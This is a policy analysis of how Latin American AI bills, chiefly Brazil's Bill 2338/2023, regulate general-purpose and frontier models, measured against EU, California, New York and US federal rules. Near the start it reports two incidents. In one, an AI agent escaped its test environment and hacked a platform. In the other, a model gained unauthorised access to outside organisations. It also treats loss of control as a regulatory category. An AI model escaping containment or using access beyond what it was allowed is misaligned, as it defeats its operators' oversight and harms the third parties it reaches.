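# How Latin American AI legislation handles general-purpose and frontier model risks

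## What are general-purpose and frontier models, and what do European and US rules require of their developers?

Legislatures across Latin America are writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI), but the region imports almost all of its most capable AI models. Its chatbots, coding assistants and office tools run mostly on models from a few companies in the United States and China. Some of these models can write software, plan scientific work and find weaknesses in computer networks, abilities that could also help someone who wants to do great harm. The European Union, California and New York already have rules for the developers of such models, so their laws are the natural comparison when examining whether Latin American bills and laws cover these models and what they would require of the companies that make them.

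### Models, systems and uses

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly changes those values until the model's outputs fit a set of data. For most of the field's history, developers trained each model for one task. A bank might train a model on its past loans, and that model could only estimate the chance that an applicant defaults. A general-purpose AI model is trained on a large amount of data and can do many different tasks. It can become part of many products, and its developer usually does not know what all of them will be. A general-purpose AI system is a product or service that runs on such a model. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on GPT models. A law can attach duties to the model or the system, and that choice determines which company must do what.

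A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so laws often use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 3.6 × 10^25. Only the larger model exceeds the European threshold for the most advanced models, which is 10^25 FLOP, and neither reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and New York chose.

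Most AI regulation is based on how a system is used. Legislators list uses that can seriously hurt people, such as hiring, credit or policing, and impose extra duties on systems used for those purposes, which the law calls high-risk systems. This approach is reasonable for a bank's loan model. If the model unfairly leads the bank to refuse an applicant, a court can examine that decision.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A general chatbot has no single intended use and may not appear on any list. No seller will declare that a model is intended for catastrophic misuse, meaning its use to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The ability that makes such misuse possible comes from training and stays in the model whoever the customer is. Deployers, the parties that use an AI system, can do little about this ability because they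 have not seen the training data and often cannot change the model. The developer can test for it, train the model to refuse and decide who gets access.

A model can cause harm even when no customer is using it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports another incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Such incidents, which no list of high-risk uses would have covered, come close to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot easily stop it.

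However, legislators who regulate models have to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones without knowing what next year's models will do. The usual threshold is based on training compute, which measures how much computation went into a model and is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute, and a law with a fixed threshold will then miss models it was meant to cover.

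### The European Union's two tiers

Most of the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The act calls a developer a "provider". It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

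Every provider of such a model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that article:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it over when an authority asks;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties;
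- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The EU AI Act's open-source exception exempts providers from drawing up technical documentation and from giving information to developers who build the model into their own systems. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence that lets others use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

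The second tier covers models with systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI. The act defines it more narrowly. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Because the definition starts from what a model can do, other parts of the act cover harm caused by a company's careless use of a weak model.

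The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes by which a model can enter the second tier. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. Designation makes up for the weakness of compute as a measure, since a model trained with less compute can still come under the stricter duties if it turns out to be dangerous or is widely used in Europe. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

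Providers can challenge the presumption. Article 52, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may include an argument that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

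Article 55 adds four duties for these models, with no exception for open-source ones. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

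These phrases are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in details such as what "state of the art" testing consists of. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. The safety chapter also makes the European rules on catastrophic risk more concrete by requiring signatories to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that they meet them in some other adequate way.

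Two further points matter for countries that mostly import models. The act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts an existing model takes on the original developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few firms that fine-tune a purchased or downloaded model (train it a little further on their own data) come near that threshold.

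### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" with providers remain the preferred first step. If these fail, the AI Office may demand information or access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

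It may also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Providers can be fined for breaking the rules on models, refusing a request for documents, answering it misleadingly or denying access to the model. A developer that withholds information to hide a breach therefore risks a fine for doing so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

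The AI Office quickly used the mildest of its enforcement powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office assumed that providers had already worked out which tier they were in, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents: how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information as of 24 November 2026. At that time,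 a group of civil society organisations was urging EU leaders to escalate to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

It is legally uncertain whether the act covers the incidents, because both happened in testing and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin cites lawyers who conclude that the Commission has no authority over testing. The Commission could respond that Article 55 obliges providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. But that duty applies only to providers of models the act already covers, which may not include a model that has never been on the market. An exemption that legislators wrote to protect university laboratories could therefore cover the period when a new frontier model is least understood.

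The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, left the two tiers and their thresholds unchanged. It postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and enlarged the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office's wider supervision covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and those embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. As a result, the EU is enforcing its rules on models before most of its rules on high-risk uses, even though the high-risk rules were the original core of the law.

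In practice, the AI Office is limited by its staff. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145 people, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The AI Office is the best-equipped regulator in this field and has a market of some 450 million people behind it, so its staffing is a useful comparison for bills that give the same job to a data protection authority with many other tasks.

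### California and New York

US state laws require less and apply to fewer companies. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

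California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework each year describing how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and leave employees free to report concerns. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

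The law says precisely what it means by catastrophe. The statute, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

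- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It excludes discrimination, disinformation and the slow erosion of public services, however large the scale. Its wording on cyberattacks is also narrow. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack is supplying human oversight, so the attack would seem to fall outside the definition even if it shut down a power grid.

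New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, notes. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must write and publish safety protocols, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience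 regulating large companies, will oversee the act and can write more detailed rules.

Penalties are small in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies with revenues in the billions can easily afford these fines, so any force these laws have comes mostly from requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks. Journalists, investors and courts can then hold developers to what they published. Regulators anywhere can also read the frameworks, even if they have no power to demand such documents themselves.

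The EU's rules are stricter in some respects and California's in others. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, while California's law contains no such power and requires no approval before release. But California's statute names biological weapons and loss of control, which the EU leaves to a voluntary code.

### Federal proposals

Federal politicians have spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of late 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and overriding one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. The effort soon moved to Congress.

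In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another text that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI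 bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The US bills pending in December 2026 are tougher on developers than earlier ones and would no longer override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions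 against third parties, and allow limits on how fast a model's capabilities may grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three has passed, and any bill still unfinished when the present Congress ends in the first days of January 2027 will have to start over.

The federal government has meanwhile relied on promises from developers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment centres on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and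 board reviews. Outside audits go beyond what California's law requires, but no statute obliges the companies to keep their promise.

### Six questions for the Latin American texts

The European and US rules differ greatly in strictness, but their drafters all had to answer the same few questions, which can be used to examine any bill.

1. Does the text define general-purpose AI? The EU act does, and the New York and California laws do so under the name "foundation model". A law with only a general definition of AI may still cover these models, but it will then treat a frontier model and a spam filter as the same kind of thing.
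2. Does it set a threshold? This can be a quantity of compute, a level of revenue, a number of users or a decision by an authority. A bill that leaves the matter to a future regulation has postponed the answer, and its effect will depend on whether anyone writes the regulation.
3. Does it put duties on the model's developer? If the duties fall only on deployers, a bank in Lima has to answer for a model that it cannot inspect. A duty on whoever supplies the finished system is an intermediate case, and reaches the model's developer only when the same company makes both.
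4. Does it define systemic risk? The definition deserves as much attention as the term. The EU act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and another law could use the same two words for effects on rights and never require a test of what the model can do.
5. Does it name catastrophic misuse? California puts weapons and mass casualties in the statute. General words such as "safety" or "security" leave a regulator free to look into these dangers, and equally free to ignore them.
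6. Who enforces it? What matters here is the authority, its powers and its staff, and whether it can get documents out of a company that has no office in the country.

A "yes" to the first question matters little without a "yes" to the third, because a definition alone imposes no obligations. The answer to the sixth question can cancel the effect of all the others.

As of December 2026, the nine countries examined here fall into three groups. Peru and El Salvador have AI laws in force. Brazil and Chile each have a bill that has passed one chamber of the legislature. Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Uruguay and Costa Rica have only proposals or strategies.

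## What would Brazil's bill require of developers of general-purpose systems?

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, has a separate section on general-purpose AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of their systems and, where they find systemic risk, meet seven requirements before a commercial release. Most of these require developers to document or disclose something. The clauses on prohibited purposes and serious incidents come closer to addressing severe harm, but much of their effect depends on regulations that nobody has written yet.

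The bill's text went through several versions in its last weeks in the Senate. On 3 December 2024, the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented in committee a version of his substitute text (a full rewrite of the bill). According to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), senators approved the substitute with one change of wording in article 44. Officials attached a revised version on 19 December and sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. The general-purpose duties (articles 29 to 33) and the rule on incidents (article 42) follow the wording and numbering of the 3 December version, as given in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*.

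Brasil de Fato, a news site, reports that Gomes removed two of its provisions, both on the integrity of information, at the opposition's request. One was a criterion for classifying new uses as high-risk, which is missing from the revised text of 19 December (Brazil's National Congress, 2024). The other was article 31, the only article in the general-purpose section that expressly required developers to mitigate risks. Later articles seem to have kept their numbers, since article 12 of the revised text still refers to article 34 for conformity assessments.

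### Systems, models and systemic risk

Article 4 defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. The system must be able to perform a wide variety of tasks and serve different purposes, including some its developer never specifically trained it for. This is close to the European definition, but the EU act defines the model rather than the system. The Brazilian bill does, however, define generative AI as a "model" designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

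Under the bill, a developer is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name or brand, whether paid or free. A Brazilian company that sells its own chatbot, built on an American model, seems to qualify. Because the chatbot is built on a large model and can do many things, the company would have to meet the duties for general-purpose systems even though it has never seen the training data. The American company would have to meet them too if it offers its own system in Brazil.

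Article 30's requirements apply whether the developer supplies the system as a standalone model or builds it into another system or product. The drafters evidently thought that a model on its own could count as a "system", and a regulator would probably agree.

Article 4 defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a "general-purpose and generative" AI system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Brazil's constitution protects life and health, so a model that helped someone cause mass deaths would meet the definition. A chatbot that gave worse advice to poor customers than to rich ones could also meet it. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or other measure of scale, although "systemic" normally suggests widespread harm.

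The bill also has no training compute threshold, capability test or list of factors such as the number of users. A developer and a regulator can both work out whether a model exceeds the European threshold, but in Brazil they could disagree about whether a model's effect on rights would be "significant" and have no figure to settle the matter. The bill has no procedure for designating models either. The closest equivalent is article 12, which allows the competent authority to reclassify an AI system after hearing the company. This authority is the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, which would coordinate a group of regulators called the SIA. Article 12 concerns a system's "degree of risk" in general, so a company could dispute whether the power extends to systemic risk.

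### Does a system have to be both general-purpose and generative?

The phrase "de propósito geral e generativa" ("general-purpose and generative") appears in both the definition of systemic risk and the duties. The section covers fewer products if a system has to be both than if either is enough.

Translations and summaries of the bill differ on whether its obligations cover only systems that are both general-purpose and generative, or systems of either kind. DataGuidance (2024) writes of "general-purpose, generative AI systems", which implies both. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, write "general-purpose or generative". Their reading deserves some weight because they work for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that contributed to the original draft. The rapporteur, Gomes, provides better evidence that either kind is covered. He explains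 that he accepted an amendment so that article 30's obligations for general-purpose systems would also cover generative ones, and an amendment that adds a category is normally meant to widen a duty. A law firm's article on Chambers, a legal directory, likewise reports that the Chamber of Deputies highlights preliminary assessments for "generative AI and general-purpose AI systems", which suggests two groups.

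The deleted article 31 gives some support to "both". It applied to generative AI alone, which suggests that the drafters left out "general-purpose" when they wanted to regulate all generative systems. "Either" is still the more likely reading, but a company facing a penalty would argue for "both". The phrase was still in the text in 2025, when two sets of proposals to the Chamber quoted it: Batista's *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (2025) in July and Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) in September. Data Privacy Brasil proposed new definitions of vulnerable groups and of several terms about data, but did not propose changing the definition of systemic risk.

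The question hardly matters for large language models, because they are both general-purpose and generative. It matters for a voice-cloning tool, which generates audio but does only one thing, and for a model that controls many kinds of robot but whose output is movement. A specialised model that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin, but it might fall outside the requirements on either reading, because it serves a narrow purpose and a protein sequence is not obviously text, image, audio, video or code.

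### The preliminary assessment

For most AI systems, assessing the degree of risk in advance is voluntary. Under article 12, a developer, distributor or deployer "may" carry out a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment made before the system goes on the market or into use. Doing so can count in a company's favor when the authorities decide on sanctions, and may give it priority in conformity assessments. Gomes notes that the assessment was compulsory in earlier versions and that he made it a good practice instead out of respect for economic freedom.

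General-purpose systems are the exception, because Article 29 states that their developer "must" carry out the assessment. The developer must also document how it developed the system and identify the expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk. This applies to models of any size unless the authorities grant a waiver.

The assessment must consider reasonably expected uses and the bill's high-risk criteria. Gomes's version incorrectly cites those criteria as "Section I of this Chapter – High Risk". Section I of that chapter contains general provisions, and the high-risk rules are in the previous chapter. A court could work out what the drafters meant. The reference to expected uses is a more serious weakness, because a developer could reasonably leave out catastrophic misuse. Article 29 does not mention "reasonably foreseeable misuse", although the drafters used that phrase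 in article 8, on human oversight of high-risk systems.

The developer also assesses its own system. If it finds systemic risk, it has to meet the seven requirements of article 30, so it has a reason to find none. Article 29 does not oblige it to publish the assessment, send it to anyone or have an outsider check it. By contrast, article 25 makes developers of high-risk systems share their preliminary assessments with the regulator of their sector. For other systems, that regulator can ask to see an assessment, or ask the company to make one, while respecting trade secrets. This safeguard depends on the regulator knowing which companies to ask.

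### Seven requirements before a commercial release

Where a system carries systemic risk, article 30 requires its developer to do seven things before making it available for commercial purposes:

1. describe the general-purpose model;
2. document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as this is appropriate and technically feasible;
3. document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate;
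4. use only datasets that it collected and handled lawfully, under adequate data governance and in line with data protection law;
5. publish a summary of the training data, following rules that the regulator has yet to write;
6. apply relevant standards to reduce energy use, other resource use and waste, and to make the system more efficient;
7. write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that other developers, distributors and deployers understand how the system works.

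Items 2 and 3 bear most directly on dangerous capabilities. Item 2 is weaker than it first appears because its verb is "document", and a developer could run two superficial tests and document them fully. By contrast, Article 18, which covers high-risk systems, requires developers to carry out tests. Item 2 arguably implies a duty to test, since a developer cannot identify and manage foreseeable risks without looking for them. But the European act is clearer because it expressly requires developers to evaluate these models.

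Item 3 has a similar problem. It requires developers to list the risks they cannot mitigate, which makes most sense if they have already mitigated the others, but article 30 does not require them to do so. It also sets no level of remaining risk at which they would have to stop.

The requirements on data and energy are more demanding. A developer that trained on unlawfully collected personal data would be in breach even if it described the data honestly. The bill therefore regulates the source of a model's training data more strictly than the model's capabilities.

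Developers would have to publish only the training-data summary. They would give instructions to the companies that use the system, but article 30 names no recipient for the test results or the list of remaining risks. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments, whereas Brazil's ANPD would have to request the equivalent documents.

### Open models, APIs, codes and waivers

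Article 30 applies to systems released under free and open-source licences as well as those sold as a service. The EU act does the same for models with systemic risk. However, the Brazilian duties arise before a release "for commercial purposes", and many companies publish their models' weights, or parameters, for anyone to download free. A university that does this has a good case for being outside the article, but a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers does not, though the bill leaves "commercial purposes" undefined. The bill's definition of putting a system on the market includes free releases, which suggests that the added words were meant to narrow the duty.

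Article 1 requires the SIA to create lighter regimes for "open and free standards and formats", except those it considers high-risk. A downloadable model may not count as a "standard" or a "format". If it does, the exception should also mention systemic risk, because a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk without appearing on any list of high-risk uses.

Many companies use a general-purpose model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Article 32 requires developers who offer this access to cooperate with the companies that build on their systems, so that those companies can mitigate risks and respect the rights in the bill. The duty applies whether or not the system poses systemic risk, and lasts as long as the developer provides and supports the service. In December 2024, Gomes limited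 it to the extent of the developer's own participation. This may be the most useful clause in the section for a bank or hospital, since it gives them a legal reason to expect answers from a supplier that otherwise dictates the contract.

Developers may write or join codes of practice to show that they comply with article 30. The ANPD would approve codes for general-purpose systems, and under article 40 the authorities would treat membership as a sign of good faith when deciding on sanctions. A good code could supply much of what the bill lacks, such as tests for whether a system helps users make biological weapons. The EU's Code of Practice adds this kind of detail to the EU's broadly worded AI Act. However, the Brazilian bill lets companies decide whether to write a code, and it does not list any subjects that a code for general-purpose systems must cover.

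Article 33 allows the ANPD, with the other members of the SIA, to decide when developers may follow simplified versions of these duties or skip them, depending on the risk and the state of technology. This makes sense for small developers, who would otherwise have to assess even a modest model. But nothing in article 33 prevents the ANPD from waiving the requirements for a system with systemic risk. The section also does not let the ANPD add duties for unusually dangerous models, although article 46 allows it to issue general rules on AI.

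### Prohibited purposes and autonomous weapons

The strongest duty to prevent misuse lies outside the general-purpose section. Article 13 bans systems intended for certain purposes, which include:

- inducing people to behave in ways that damage their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same effect;
- predicting who will commit crimes from personality or past behaviour;
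- enabling the production or spread of child sexual abuse material.

The article also bans autonomous weapons, illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state, and most live facial recognition in public. It requires every developer to adopt measures to curb the use of its systems for any of the banned uses, whether or not those systems have been found to pose systemic risk. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for child abuse material would be an obvious way to comply.

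On the ordinary meaning of the words, the list of prohibited uses does not include expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, so the duty to curb those uses does not cover it. Zanatta and Rielli read the ban broadly. They think it forbids marketing an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals at home, and language models that play characters and encourage users to harm themselves. The second example fits the text well, but the first fits only if the app encourages its users, because the ban is on inducing behaviour. A chatbot that gives instructions to someone who already intends to make a nerve agent has not induced that person to make it.

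The bill bans autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Read literally, this definition could cover an AI agent that chooses computer networks and breaks into them by itself, in which case developers would have a duty to prevent autonomous cyberattacks. However, a court might well decide that "weapon" means a physical one. Article 1 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, which is a large exception because armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons. Data Privacy Brasil has asked deputies to make the exclusion subject to due process and the principles of the bill. Even without that change, the ban would apply to police forces, private companies and criminals.

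### New high-risk uses and serious incidents

The high-risk list in article 14 includes AI used as a safety component in water, electricity and traffic systems, but not AI used to attack them. Article 15 lets the SIA add uses that meet at least one of ten criteria. One criterion is a high potential for systemic harm, "such as to cybersecurity". Others concern the extent of the harm, how far it can be reversed and significant risks to collective health. Under these criteria, the SIA could list the automated search for weaknesses in computer networks as high-risk. Developers of systems for that purpose would then have to test them, assess their impact on rights and share the results with a regulator.

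A regulator worried about severe harm could use this power, but the power has two limits. Additions require public participation and an analysis of the regulation's likely effects, which take time. And the SIA can list only applications, so a general model would not become high-risk merely because it is good at finding such weaknesses.

Article 42 requires developers, distributors and deployers to report serious security incidents to the authority for their sector, including those that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure or cause grave damage to property or the environment. The authority can then order measures to reverse or reduce the effects. These categories cover much of what people mean by an AI catastrophe, and they apply regardless of how the system was classified beforehand. However, no one has to report until the authority has set a deadline and defined what counts as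 serious. California's law, by contrast, sets deadlines in the statute itself.

### Research, testing and internal use

Article 1 exempts systems used in research, testing and development before they go on the market or into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply, and testing "under real conditions" must comply with the bill. If researchers connect an agent to the open internet during a test, that may count as real conditions, and the bill would then apply. An experiment in a sealed environment would be exempt, and might stay exempt even if the agent unexpectedly escaped, since the company never intended to test it in the real world.

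The bill is less clear about a model that a company uses internally for months before release. If engineers use the model to help build the next one, that is development, and the exemption seems to apply. If they use it to run the company's accounts, they have arguably put it into service, a term that article 4 does not define. The company would then count as a deployer and lose the exemption. Even then, article 30's requirements would not apply, because they concern release for commercial purposes. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model in-house, give it wide access to company systems and never have to document its risks under that article.

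The EU act has a similar gap for models that have not reached the market, but unlike the Brazilian section, it requires providers of covered models to deal with systemic risks from development.

### Is there any duty to reduce a risk?

The deleted article 31 would have required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before a commercial release, and to show the SIA evidence of this when asked. It named risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. It did not mention weapons, but the right to life is a fundamental right, so a regulator could have used the article against a model that gave dangerous help. The article would also have applied without any finding of systemic risk, so a developer could not have avoided it by concluding in a self-assessment that its model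 posed none.

Without article 31, a duty to mitigate has to be inferred from other clauses. Article 3 lists prevention, precaution and mitigation among the bill's principles, and article 13 obliges developers to curb the prohibited uses. Article 17 requires everyone in the supply chain to guarantee the "segurança" (which means both safety and security) of their systems, as regulations will specify. A determined regulator could use article 17 to require a great deal, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against the theft of model weights. Until there are regulations, a developer would struggle to know what the article requires, and a court might hesitate to punish a company for misinterpreting it. Unlike the EU act, the bill does not expressly require developers to protect a model against intruders.

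The bill also does not require a developer to withhold a model that is too dangerous. The closest equivalent is in article 23, which applies to public bodies. A government agency must stop using a high-risk system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that an impact assessment finds. A private developer that cannot do the same for a general-purpose system must record the remaining risks and may then release the system.

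Supporters of a documentation-based law have a reasonable case, but it depends on someone reading the documents, and article 30 does not require developers to send them to a regulator. Records make later liability easier to prove, and a company that has written down a serious danger will find it awkward to sell the product anyway. A regulator new to the subject also needs to see what developers know before it can set sensible limits.

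### An imaginary developer

Suppose a Canadian company, Boreal, trains a large language model in Toronto. Before release, its staff discover that the model can help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. They train it to refuse such requests, and it then refuses 95% of them. In March, Boreal starts selling Brazilian businesses access to the model through an API. In June, it publishes the model's weights for free download under an open licence.

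Article 1 would exempt Boreal's training and laboratory tests even if they had taken place in São Paulo, so Boreal would not have to tell a Brazilian regulator about the virus result. Under article 4, Boreal is the developer of a general-purpose, generative system, so article 29 requires it to make a preliminary assessment.

Boreal's lawyers list the expected uses as customer service, programming, tutoring and recruitment, and note that recruitment is on the high-risk list. The virus result is harder to classify, since none of Boreal's customers is likely to grow viruses. A cautious lawyer would record a systemic risk because an epidemic threatens the right to life, while a less cautious one would cite the refusal rate and the expected uses and record none. Boreal could defend either answer under the bill's text.

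If Boreal records no systemic risk, article 30 does not apply. If it records one, it must describe the model, file its test results, list the remaining 5% as a risk it could not mitigate, publish a summary of its training data and write instructions for customers. It must also have trained the model on lawful data and followed the relevant energy standards. It does not have to raise the refusal rate, and it may start selling in March.

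One of Boreal's first customers is a recruitment firm in São Paulo that builds a tool for screening job applications and sells it under its own name. This makes the firm the developer of a high-risk system, with duties to test it, reduce discriminatory bias and assess its impact on rights. Boreal has to cooperate under article 32, and the firm can ask Boreal for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets. The bill works well here because the harm is familiar and both companies are easy to identify. Boreal can also monitor how customers use the API and close accounts used for prohibited purposes. Under article 19, text and images the system generates must carry an identifier of their origin, as far as the state of technology allows.

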